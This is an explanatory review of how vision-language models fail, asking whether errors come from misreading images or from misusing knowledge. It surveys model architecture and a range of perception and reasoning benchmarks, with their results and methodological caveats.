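# Perception and conception in vision-language models: whether failures come from seeing or from using knowledge

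## What perception and conception mean, and where an answer can go wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People ask VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and identify plants. They also ask about facts the image doesn't show, such as where an actor comes from or where an animal lives. A model can get such a question wrong because it misread the image or because it made a mistake after reading the image correctly, and the answer alone seldom shows which happened.

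*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was shown a picture of Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, and asked what country the palace is in. The model answered "In Beijing". It might have identified the palace correctly but had the wrong location stored for it, or it might have mistaken the palace for another one. When asked "Is this Mukden Palace?", the model replied that it was the Forbidden City, which is in Beijing, so it had recalled a true fact about the wrong building. If it had named a country, as asked, it would have said "China", which is right for both palaces, and the mistaken identification would have gone unnoticed.

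Their other example shows the opposite failure, in which the model recognized the animal but got a fact about it wrong. The model said a moth was native to the East Coast of North America. When asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, it correctly said yes, but pale tussock moths are native to Asia and Europe.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs consist of three neural networks in a row: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes this arrangement for Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models.

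The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. Its vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in relation to its surroundings. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 works on images of 896 by 896 pixels and divides them into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

The connector then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers call the connector's output visual tokens. Many connectors also reduce the number of vectors. Gemma 3 averages its 4,096 vectors down to 256 visual tokens, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one token. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied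 three somewhat older open models, including LLaVA, which keeps all 576 of its patch vectors, and Idefics2, which reduces the same number to 64.

Finally, the language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. Li and colleagues put the whole process into one line:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image, ψ is the vision encoder, CONN is the connector, and σ is the question, whose words φ turns into vectors. FLAT joins the visual and text sequences, and LM is the language model. In most current VLMs, the visual tokens come before the question and cannot attend to anything after them. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that these tokens therefore carry information only from the image. The model processes the image the same way whatever the user asks.

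Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer (chain-of-thought), and the Qwen Team trains separate "thinking" variants to do this. The extra text lets the model combine facts and check steps, but it does not by itself make the model examine the image again. According to *From Perception to Cognition*, a survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), most models encode the image once and never return to it while they reason. In these models, longer reasoning does not restore a detail that is missing from the visual tokens.

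Some models are designed differently. Llama 3.2 feeds image information into the language model through extra layers instead of placing visual tokens in the text sequence. Others drop the encoder and feed the patches almost directly to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model's early layers then do the encoder's work. Such a model can still misread an image, but it has no separate component for seeing.

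### Where the information can drop out

A detail may never enter the model's internal representation. Small print is lost when a model shrinks every image to one fixed size. The encoder's training can also cause details to be missed. Zhou and colleagues trace early models' trouble seeing details to CLIP, an encoder trained to match whole images with whole captions, a task that offers little reward for recording what is in one corner.

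The connector may also lose detail that the encoder had captured. Li and colleagues tested this by training another network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. Where it rebuilt a patch badly, the detail was hard to recover. In one photograph, LLaVA was asked to read the fifth number and answered "18" instead of "8", and patches covering that number were among the ten worst rebuilt in the image. Across a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, poor reconstruction of the relevant patches went with lower accuracy for LLaVA and Idefics2, though not clearly for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a bad reconstruction may mean either that the connector discarded the detail or that the rebuilding network wasn't able to learn the task. A connector can also change a representation for the better. Qwen2.5-VL's connector almost completely changed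 which images counted as similar, and its output was more useful than its input for finding pictures of the same bird species.

Even when the visual evidence is intact, the model may fail to recognize the thing pictured, as with Mukden Palace. Or it may recognize the thing but give a wrong fact about it, as with the moth. In that case, the model may lack the fact, or it may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it when only a picture identifies the thing. Vo and colleagues distinguish these two explanations by asking again with the thing's name in the question.

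Inference can also fail, even when the model has the visual information it needs. For example, a model may correctly identify bananas as yellow but wrongly conclude that they are not ripe enough to eat.

The remaining possibility is that the model perceives the evidence but does not use it. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. The model may not have encoded the red, or it may have encoded it but not used it in the answer. The second case is a use failure, meaning a wrong answer despite a correct perception of the evidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports apparent use failures in which a change to the image did not change the answer, although a simple classifier could usually detect the change in the encoder's output.

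In such cases, the model often relies on a language prior, the answer that the question's wording or general knowledge makes likely before the model uses the image. Bananas are usually yellow, so "yellow" is a good guess about the color of any banana. *VLind-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests for reliance on language priors, includes a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. A model that answers from its prior will report a torch.

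These points of failure are harder to separate in a working model than in theory. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual representations in three VLMs and found that the language model could largely compensate. Concepts also affect what a model can do with visual detail. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models were much better at matching shapes, faces and parts of objects when these had names.

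### Two words for two kinds of work

Perception means extracting the objects, attributes, counts, positions and text visible in the image. Conception means applying concepts, stored knowledge or inference to what the model has seen. Benchmark authors usually call conception "knowledge", "reasoning" or "cognition".

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) drew this division early and carefully in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, which sorted the questions in VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, into perception and reasoning questions. They defined perception questions as those a system can answer by detecting that something exists, or by recognizing physical properties, relative positions, text or symbols, simple activities or the number of objects. These questions, such as "What color is the banana?", require at most one step of reasoning and no common knowledge beyond what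 is visible. Reasoning questions, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", require combining perception with prior knowledge, inference or both.

This division does not depend on difficulty. Selvaraju and colleagues classify counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square object as perception, though they consider it arguably harder than the question about the banana. They also classify spatial relations as perception, whereas earlier researchers had counted them as reasoning. They describe their strict division as "a simplification of a continuous and complex reality, albeit a useful one".

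Later authors kept the term perception but contrasted it with different things. *MMBench* (2023) contrasts it with reasoning, in the sense of drawing conclusions from gathered information. Fu, Chen and colleagues' *MME* (2023) contrasts it with cognition, which combines perceived information with the language model's knowledge and covers arithmetic, translation and computer code as well as common sense. Zhou and colleagues instead use "cognition" for a process of planning, observing and verifying in which the model decides when and where to examine the image again. Under that definition, choosing where to look would count as cognition, even though its purpose is to see better.

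A model can be strong in knowledge and weak in reasoning, or the reverse. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examines abstract puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from worked examples, typically ten at most, and applies it to a new case. Facts about the world don't help with these puzzles. Answering where a pale tussock moth lives, by contrast, takes a fact and hardly any inference. A single "reasoning" score over both kinds of question does not show which ability a model lacks.

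### Why naming things sits on the line

Entity recognition means matching what is visible to a particular named thing, such as a species, a landmark or a painting. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why this takes both perception and conception, using a painting of two bearded men in reddish robes. One line of reasoning starts from a description of the men as scholars in a dim study and leads to *The Two Doctors*, a different picture. Another starts from two keys beside the seated man, uses the fact that keys are the attribute of Saint Peter, and correctly identifies the men as Saints Peter and Paul. The second answer depends on seeing the keys and on already knowing their connection to Peter, which the painting doesn't show.

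Benchmarks accordingly differ in how they classify the task. Fu and colleagues count the recognition of celebrities, landmarks and artworks as perception. *Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization* (2025) lists the recognition of specific objects under cognition, along with the recognition of actions, and puts color and counting under perception. The choice affects what a score means. Under Fu and colleagues' scheme, a model that learns the names of a thousand more actors improves its perception score without seeing any better.

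*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested how well 18 models identify organisms at several levels of classification. On average, they named the phylum correctly for 72.5% of the images, the family for 38.2% and the species, by its scientific name, for 12.3%. Related species differ in small details, so limited perception could explain the decline. However, the models averaged only 3.9% when they had to supply a common name unaided, yet could pick the correct name from four options on the same images. The paper concludes that the models have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it unprompted. This is plausible, but a model can also guess or eliminate options, so success with four options is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) attributes failures of this kind to a combination of limited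 visual features, weak links between names and appearances, and patchy knowledge of rare categories.

### What an accuracy score leaves open, and why it matters

Every failure described above lowers an accuracy score in the same way, and the score also counts answers that are right for bad reasons. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a model that correctly answers that a banana is ripe, then answers that the bananas in the picture are mostly green. If a model gets both questions right, its reasoning is at least consistent with what it perceived. If it gets the color right but the ripeness wrong, that suggests faulty reasoning. If it gets both wrong, the misperception could explain both errors, so we can't judge the reasoning from this test. The color question is also an imperfect check, because a model may use the banana's color to judge ripeness and still fail to connect that color with the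 word "yellow".

Different causes need different remedies. If detail never reaches the language model, the remedy is a better encoder or higher resolution. *Q-Zoom* (2026) describes three common ways to increase resolution: adding a second encoder for high-resolution images, cutting a large image into tiles, and adapting the encoder to images of any size. If recognition is weak, the remedy is training that links names to appearances. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team built a large collection of images of named entities, including animals, plants, landmarks and food, with captions that identify each entity and describe how it looks.

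A model that lacks facts needs more factual training or retrieval, in which the system looks up a text and adds it to the question. But retrieval depends on recognition, so a model that mistakes a photograph of Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City would look up the wrong article. Longer reasoning suits errors of inference, and it can also help a model name things if the model looks for distinguishing details as it reasons. When Min and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning such details in their reasoning, recognition accuracy rose by about two percentage points, even though the researchers didn't try to teach them new entities. If a model encodes visual evidence but ignores it, Veikherman and colleagues recommend work on how the language model finds and uses its visual tokens, since a sharper encoder would only add information to a system that already leaves some unused.

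## Tests that need almost no knowledge, and what current models still misread

A wrong answer is easiest to explain when the question requires no special facts and hardly any inference, because the error then probably lies in perception. Several benchmarks use such questions, though none completely rules out other causes.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *HumanSightBench* that what looks like misperception can come from a language prior, missing background knowledge, an ambiguous question, or a question with more than one acceptable answer. Each of their 2,876 questions had to be clear, have a single correct answer, depend on the image and be solvable for people. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

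### Figures drawn by a program

Researchers can test perception while requiring little knowledge by generating the images themselves. For *The Percept-V Challenge*, Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) wrote programs for 30 tasks that draw simple colored shapes, grids and mazes. The programs also compute the right answers, so nobody has to label the images. Models can't have seen the images in training because they are newly generated.

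The tasks cover the seven skills in the Test of Visual Perceptual Skills, a standard test for people. The skills include telling similar shapes apart, finding a figure in clutter and recognizing an incomplete outline. Two involve memory, which examiners test by removing the picture before they ask about it. The picture stays available to a model throughout, so Ghosh and colleagues treat their versions of these two tasks as tests of scanning and transcription.

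The best of the eight models Ghosh and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got 66.9% of the answers right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 55.2% and its older GPT-4o scored 31.7%, while people scored very high. The models averaged 91% on the easiest task and 2.6% on the hardest, which required identifying the colors present in an image. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the models confused similar colors, such as turquoise and blue, even though the test provided color samples.

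Every model got worse as the number of objects grew. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a lack of robustness to visual complexity, but longer answers may explain part of the decline. In eight of the tasks, the answer is an ordered list that gets longer as the problem grows. If one wrong item makes the whole list count as wrong, a model that reads each object correctly 95% of the time will get only about 36% of 20-item lists right (0.95^20), even if it reads crowded images as accurately as sparse ones.

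*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) takes a similar approach with 2,612 questions on 1,758 generated images, which include both flat drawings and realistic 3D scenes. The tasks include counting overlapping shapes, reading letters that barely stand out from the background and choosing the piece that completes a broken outline. Seven people averaged 96.5%, and the best model about 50%. Another task is to pick which of four groups of shapes matches a given one, where the three wrong options differ slightly from it, for example in size or rotation. On this task the gap between people and models grew from 12% to 45% as the images got harder.

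These scores are a poor guide to current models, since the strongest systems in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in 2024. Kanade and Ganu also set each task's range of difficulty by noting where GPT-4o began to fail often, so a score near 50% is weak evidence of how often even those models misread ordinary images.

Tests that use generated figures require almost no knowledge, but some still require inference. Percept-V includes solving mazes and sorting lines by length, and 13 of its tasks involve counting. Selvaraju and colleagues classed counting as perception, but Ghosh and colleagues call it a basic reasoning skill, which they included mainly because numbers are easy to grade. GPT-5-mini scored 47.7% on the tasks with counting and 60.9% on the others, so counting may explain some of its errors. Gemma 4, by contrast, counted circles perfectly but sorted them correctly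 only 31.5% of the time. It may have misjudged their sizes or made mistakes in ordering them, and the score doesn't show which.

### Puzzles for children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, drew on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 pictures from the web, discarded those that required much reading or any cultural knowledge, and wrote questions about the rest. They kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer and on how to derive it from the picture. The final 388 questions involve tasks such as following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and finding the one figure that differs from the others.

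Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7%. In a pilot study, it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. It was especially bad at following lines, scoring 13.2% where adults scored 89.5%. Chen and colleagues found that models tend to lose track of a curve where it crosses another.

Chen and colleagues describe no selection step that depends on whether models failed a question. This makes BabyVision better evidence of a real gap than a test whose difficulty was tuned to a model's weaknesses. But some of its puzzles require more than perception. Completing a pattern, for example, requires inferring the rule behind it.

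Having to answer in words may also add errors. People usually solve a maze by drawing the route, and a model that follows the route correctly may still describe it badly. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second version in which image generators mark the solution on the picture. The generators showed promise at following lines and telling figures apart, but were not reliable overall.

### Questions built from earlier failures

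Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionBench*, collected leading models' mistakes on 42 existing benchmarks. They looked for the earliest failure in each response, because a wrong final step may result from an earlier misreading, such as a misread number. They sorted these failures by type and identified ten basic perceptual abilities from them. They then wrote 3,000 short-answer questions, each meant to test one ability.

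In July 2026, none of the 16 leading models tested reached 60%. On average, the models did worst on questions that test for hallucination, which here means reporting things the image doesn't show. Models with similar total scores often had very different strengths, so a single perception score can hide which abilities a model lacks.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The newest models do much better on a broader set of easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, 316 of which include an image. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People working without tools tried a quarter of the questions and answered 90.8% of those correctly. The researchers attributed all the people's misses to human error rather than unclear questions.

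Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether a model gets an easy question right every time. They put each question to each model six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has 83% accuracy on that question, but its chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. The questions come in groups of four: an original and three variants that require the same skill. Multiplying the four results gives the chance that all 16 answers in a group are correct. By this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

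The same data show how often answers change when a question is repeated. Kelly and colleagues report the chance that at least one of four answers is right and the chance that all four are. The difference is the share of questions on which a model would give both right and wrong answers in four tries. This share is 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 31% for the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's few remaining errors are therefore on questions it fails every time.

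Vision was a weak area for most of these models. By the 16-answer measure, the top nine scored between 83% and 98% on groups of mathematical and symbolic questions, but between 62% and 90% on groups of visual questions.

Extra reasoning also helped far less on visual questions than on mathematical ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, like many current models, has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. Changing this from high to low cut its score on mathematical groups from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual groups only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A likely explanation is that reasoning can correct a mistake in a calculation but can't recover a detail lost when the model encoded the image. A ceiling can't explain the small effect on visual groups, because even the higher score was well below 100%.

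When a model failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers. A model without the underlying skill should have failed all four, so such errors don't justify the broad conclusion that a model "can't count" or "can't judge positions". Models can usually do both but fail on particular pictures, often because objects overlap or partly hide one another.

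### Labeling the cause of each error

When questions also require inference, some researchers examine the wrong answers one by one, usually with another model as the labeler.

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 identify the cause of each wrong answer from the question, the correct answer, the failed response and any image. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. The largest causes were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element. Gemini 4 Carbon then labeled the same failures. It attributed 72% of them to perception and assigned the same cause as Claude in 84% of cases. But the researchers only spot-checked the labels by hand, and the two models may agree because they share a bias.

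*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) labels failures on harder questions. Its 522 tasks are about things an image or video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stops running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Without the images and videos, it got only 6.6%, so language priors can't explain much of its success.

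The researchers divided errors into three families:

- **Perception:** the model misreads something visible, such as what an object is, which way it faces, how large it is or whether it is in front of something else.
- **Latent inference:** the model misses or misreads something the scene only implies, such as an earlier event, a hidden quantity or a person's intention.
- **Reasoning:** the model has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion.

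Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were perception errors, 41% were latent errors and 5% were reasoning errors. Perception errors made up 66% of failures on images, while latent errors made up 57% of failures on videos. Guo and colleagues attribute this difference to videos containing more for a model to miss. Models overlooked the decisive clue in 28% of video failures, compared with 15% of image failures.

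Two other differences probably contribute. The videos came with different questions, since 46 of the 51 tasks about people's beliefs and intentions use video, while the spatial tasks mostly use still images. Many models also received only a sample of frames, at most two per second and 500 in total, and some models could take far fewer. GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos rose by 17.9 points when the researchers raised the limit from 10 frames to 500, so a model may miss a clue because it never received the frame that showed it.

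The shares also depend on where the researchers drew the line between perception and latent inference. They count a missed clue as a latent-inference error, although the clue is often visible. Counting every missed clue as a perception error would raise perception's share from 53% to about 74%. Conversely, they count judging whether a car fits into a gap as perception, though it involves estimating distances that a flat image shows only indirectly. The 53% is therefore not directly comparable with the 73% that Kelly and colleagues found.

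The labeler, Claude Opus 5, also had little information to work with. It saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, but not the image, and GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged only 40 tokens. One image shows a robot lying upside down. When asked what would need to happen for it to move by itself, GPT-6 Sol replied that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels. We can't tell from this answer whether the model failed to notice that the robot was upside down, or noticed but failed to consider it.

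A longer explanation gives a labeler more evidence, but it may not match how the model arrived at its answer. Labeling by hand, as researchers have done for errors on abstract puzzles, doesn't solve this problem.

Labeling only wrong answers also misses cases where a model misperceives the image but still answers correctly. Kanade and Ganu looked for these cases in 150 puzzles like those in IQ tests. They paired each puzzle with a question about something visible in it, such as the number of triangles, and examined the models' written reasoning for misreadings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41% of the puzzles, and 29% of its correct solutions contained perception errors.

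That amounts to about 18 solutions by one older model, so the percentage is imprecise. Some may have been lucky guesses, and in others the misread detail may not have affected the answer. Still, a correct answer to a reasoning question doesn't prove that the model saw the image correctly.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They acknowledge that the questions were therefore chosen to expose weaknesses and are not a sample of everyday use. This selection raises the error rate and can also exaggerate the share of errors due to perception.

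Suppose a model answers 1,000 image questions and 1,000 text questions, and makes 50 errors on each set. It always fails the same 50 image questions because it can't make out those pictures. Its text errors are random slips that fall on different questions each time. A researcher then retests the model on only the 100 questions it failed. It fails all 50 image questions again, but at a slip rate of 5% it fails only two or three of the text questions. Perception now seems to cause about 95% of the errors, when its real share is half.

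The effect in *Humanity's First Exam* is probably much smaller. The researchers used several models and several tries, which would have caught more of the questions prone to slips. Sixteen of the 18 models they later tested also came out after they had finished collecting questions. But other filters also favored vision. They dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could solve, and people did better on visual questions (84%) than on mathematical ones (76%). They also excluded anything that needs expert knowledge, so few errors could come from missing facts. The 73% is perception's share of errors on easy questions, and its share of all the errors users encounter could be much lower.

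PerceptionBench is even more selective, because Lin and colleagues derived its ten abilities from model failures and then used only the failures of perception. Its low scores show that models remain weak where they were already known to be weak. They can't show that perception is a bigger problem than knowledge or reasoning, because the benchmark excludes knowledge and reasoning by design.

Guo and colleagues selected questions in the opposite way, with reviewers rejecting any that a viewer could answer immediately from an enlarged view of the relevant area. About two thirds of the proposed questions failed the first review, mostly for this reason or because people might disagree about the answer. Perception errors still made up just over half of the models' failures. Together with the BabyVision scores, this is better evidence of a general weakness in perception than the 73% figure. The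 low share of reasoning errors is less informative, because the researchers also excluded questions that require calculation or specialized knowledge.

### Letting the model look again

Many current models can use software to crop, enlarge and measure an image before they answer. If this corrects an error, the image contained the necessary detail and the model missed it at first.

Guo and colleagues gave four models such tools for 388 of their tasks. Claude Opus 5 improved most, from 30.8% to 51.3%. Across the four models, failures fell from 944 to 759, with overlooked clues falling from 154 to 110 and misidentified objects or people from 181 to 147. But the models took overlapping things to be aligned in depth almost as often as before, in 101 cases compared with 102. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't reveal how far apart things are. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking, because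 some models also reasoned at much greater length when they had tools. Even with tools, the best score was 59.3%, far below people's.

Models can also learn to look more effectively. Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models to find buttons and other targets in screenshots by cropping and enlarging parts of the image. They trained only the language model, leaving the vision encoder and connector unchanged. After the models learned the basic procedure from examples, a second stage rewarded them for choosing useful crops. This raised their PerceptionBench scores by about 3 and 7 percentage points, although the training used only screenshots.

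Some errors on a perception test come from where a model looks rather than from a defect in its encoder. Training that rewarded only the final answer improved the models' performance on screenshots but lowered their PerceptionBench scores, so the gain on PerceptionBench depended on teaching them how to inspect an image.

More inspection doesn't always help, though. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gave models 161 tasks on scientific images, along with tools for running code and viewing images. The tasks require some scientific knowledge, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of a perception failure than in the simpler tests. The company ran each task three times and gave credit only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro got about as many tasks right at least once as GPT-6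 Astra did, but got only 45% right all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored nearly the same, 60% against 59%.

A model can inspect an image many times and still misread it. One task asks for the approximate molecular weight of a protein that appears as a faint spot, numbered 22, in an image of a gel. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50 to 70 kDa. Artificial Analysis concluded that Grok had probably relied on the printed number and its arrow instead of the spot. The number sits at about 53 kDa on the scale, which is within Grok's range, while the spot sits at about 49 kDa, which is below it.

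## Asking about perception and knowledge separately

Perception tests isolate seeing by leaving out questions that require knowledge. Researchers can also keep a question that requires both seeing and knowledge and add simpler questions about the same image, such as asking what color the banana is as well as whether it is ripe.

The simpler questions have to be about the same content as the harder ones. *Benchmarking Multi-Image Understanding in Vision and Language Models* (2024) comes close to separating perception from conception. It gives a model several images per question and reports separate scores for perception, knowledge, reasoning and multi-hop reasoning, which chains several steps together. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best model tested, scored 75.7% on reasoning but only 49.7% on perception. The two scores come from different questions, and the perception questions may just have been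 harder, which could explain why the model seems to reason so well about things it often can't see. The knowledge scores are even less informative, because all eleven other models scored below the 37.6% that random guessing would earn.

### Three questions, one point

*MMEvalPro* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that models did well on three popular benchmarks without seeing the images. GPT-4o answered 54.9% of a sample of college-level questions correctly with the images and 46.1% without them. In ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, 43% of the questions didn't need the image. One of these asks whether a sable or a New Zealand falcon has feet adapted for grabbing prey.

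Huang and colleagues took 2,138 questions from these benchmarks. For each one, they had graduate students write a perception question about something visible in the image and a knowledge question about a fact or rule needed for the solution. Two other people checked every set. A model earns credit only if it answers all three questions correctly, and the researchers call the resulting score genuine accuracy.

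The main example is a geometry problem. In triangle ABC, the lines that bisect the angles at B and C meet at a point O. The angle at A is 110°, and the model must find angle BOC. Since the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, the angles at B and C total 70°. Their halves total 35°, which leaves 145° for angle BOC. In general, angle BOC is 90° plus half the angle at A.

GPT-4o used this formula and chose 145°. The perception question was how many triangles the figure contains. The correct answer is two, ABC and OBC, but GPT-4o counted five. Two of its triangles would need a line from A to O, which the figure doesn't have, and it counted OBC twice. For the knowledge question, on the general relation between the two angles, GPT-4o chose 180° minus half the angle at A, which contradicts the formula it had just used.

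The contradiction is good evidence that the model couldn't reliably derive the rule, although it could recall it. The miscount is much weaker evidence, because a model could solve the original problem properly from its wording, without looking at the figure.

### What the stricter score does

A person who guesses on a question with four options has a 1 in 4 chance of being right. The chance of guessing three such questions correctly is

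1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Random guessing scores slightly higher on MMEvalPro, at 2.5%, because some questions have fewer options. The table shows each kind of model's best score in each column, averaged over the three source benchmarks.

| | Original questions | Average of all three questions | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31.3% | 29.0% | 2.5% |
| Best text-only model | 53.0% | 42.0% | 8.1% |
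| Best multimodal model | 67.6% | 64.6% | 31.2% |
| Graduate students | 72.7% | 80.3% | 62.9% |

On the original questions, the best model with images was 14.6 points ahead of the best one without. Under the stricter rule, the lead grew to 23.1 points, even though all the scores fell. The rule therefore removes most of the credit a model can earn without the images, as Huang and colleagues intended.

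The gap between people and the best model grew more, from 5.1 points to 31.7. (Huang and colleagues give 8.0 points for the original questions, but that is the gap between people and GPT-4o, which wasn't the best model on them.) Much of this growth is arithmetic, because requiring several correct answers widens almost any gap between a strong test taker and a weaker one. Counting each question separately, people were right 80.3% of the time and the best model 64.6%, a difference of about 16 points. If the three answers in a set were independent, people would get all three right about 52% of the time and the model about 27%, a difference of 25 points.

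The gap also varied across question sets. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, the best model by the stricter measure, trailed people by 65 points on the mathematical problems but only by 14 on the college-level questions and 17 on ScienceQA. The graduate students got only 49.2% of the original college-level questions right, less than GPT-4o. Such comparisons also depend on how people are tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested 153 people on image questions from ten benchmarks and found that their accuracy varied greatly with how long they saw the image and whether they read the question first. Of the 101 benchmark reports it examined, about half had no human baseline and very few described the viewing conditions.

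All the models Huang and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the 31.7 points describe only older models. Their data are still useful for judging the method, because they show how the three answers relate to each other. On the mathematical problems, GPT-4o answered 57.3% of the perception questions correctly overall, and 53.6% on the problems whose original question it got right. Solving a problem did not make the model more likely to have passed the perception question that was supposed to be a step toward the solution. The same was true on the other two benchmarks and for the other multimodal model that the researchers analyzed this way. By contrast, the graduate students' perception score on the college-level problems rose from 80.7% overall to 93.6% on those whose original question they got right.

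Huang and colleagues take such inconsistency as a sign that models get answers right without understanding them. But if a model had solved some problems properly and guessed the rest, it should have answered more of the perception questions correctly for the problems it solved. Either the models hardly ever solved a problem in the expected way, or many of the perception questions tested something the models didn't need, like the number of triangles, but we can't tell which from the scores.

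### Testing the prerequisites first

In MMEvalPro, a model answers all three questions whatever it gets wrong. *VLind-Bench* uses its simpler questions as entry requirements instead. It counts an item toward its score for language priors only if the model has passed three other tests on the same content. For the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, the four tests are:

- **Commonsense knowledge:** The model sees an ordinary picture of the statue. Going by common sense, it must call "The Statue of Liberty is holding a torch" true and the same statement about a sword false.
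- **Visual perception:** The model sees the picture with the sword. It must agree that the Statue of Liberty is in it and deny that an umbrella is.
- **Commonsense bias:** The picture with the sword comes with a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword instead of a torch. The prompt tells the model to follow the sentence and forget common sense. It must now call the sword statement true and the torch statement false.
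- **Language prior:** The model judges the same two statements again, with the picture but without the sentence.

The commonsense bias test is included because some models resist statements that contradict common sense, even when instructed in text to accept them. Such a model would also fail on the picture, but because of this bias rather than because it had ignored the image. Each test uses one true and one false statement, so a model that answers "true" to everything fails all four, and one that answers at random passes each test a quarter of the time.

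The score for language priors is

S = (items that pass the language prior test) / (items that passed the earlier tests)

A higher score means the model relies less on priors. The benchmark has 302 of these situations, covering 11 subjects such as diet, habitat and history. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, an image generator drew the pictures, and graduate students screened both.

Staging the tests reveals a difference between two older open models with nearly equal overall scores. LLaVA-1.5 13B passed the language prior test on 20.9% of all items and InstructBLIP 7B on 21.0%, both below chance. On items where they had passed the earlier tests, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. InstructBLIP therefore did better on items where it had failed a prerequisite than on items where it had passed them all. Some of those successes were probably luck, and in others the model may not have known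 the fact and so had no prior to overcome.

Staged scores are hard to compare across models because each model is graded on a different set of items. LLaVA-NeXT 72B passed the language prior test on slightly more of all items than the 34B version, 46.7% against 44.5%, but its staged score was lower, 58.6% against 61.1%. The larger model had met the requirements on more items, and if the additional ones were harder, that alone would lower its staged score. *VLind-Bench* concludes that larger models rely less on priors, but this pair of models doesn't support that conclusion.

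The perception test in the example also checks only whether the model recognizes the statue, not whether it can see the sword. A model that can't see the sword would pass, learn about the sword from the sentence in the third test, and then fail the fourth. The benchmark would record this as reliance on a language prior when the cause was poor perception. Asking "Is there a sword in the image?" would reveal the perception failure.

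GPT-4o led in 2024 with a staged score of 89.8%. OmniLMM, a 12B model whose training used human corrections of hallucinated passages, reached 81.4%, far above the 58.6% of the much larger LLaVA-NeXT 72B. This suggests that training can teach a model to rely on the image more. But OmniLMM scored zero on the items about weight, and even GPT-4o scored only 61.0% on them. Asking the models to reason step by step raised LLaVA-NeXT 72B's staged score to 72.8% but lowered OmniLMM's to 50.8%. The smaller models often gave their final answer before the reasoning, so the instruction often failed to make them reason first.

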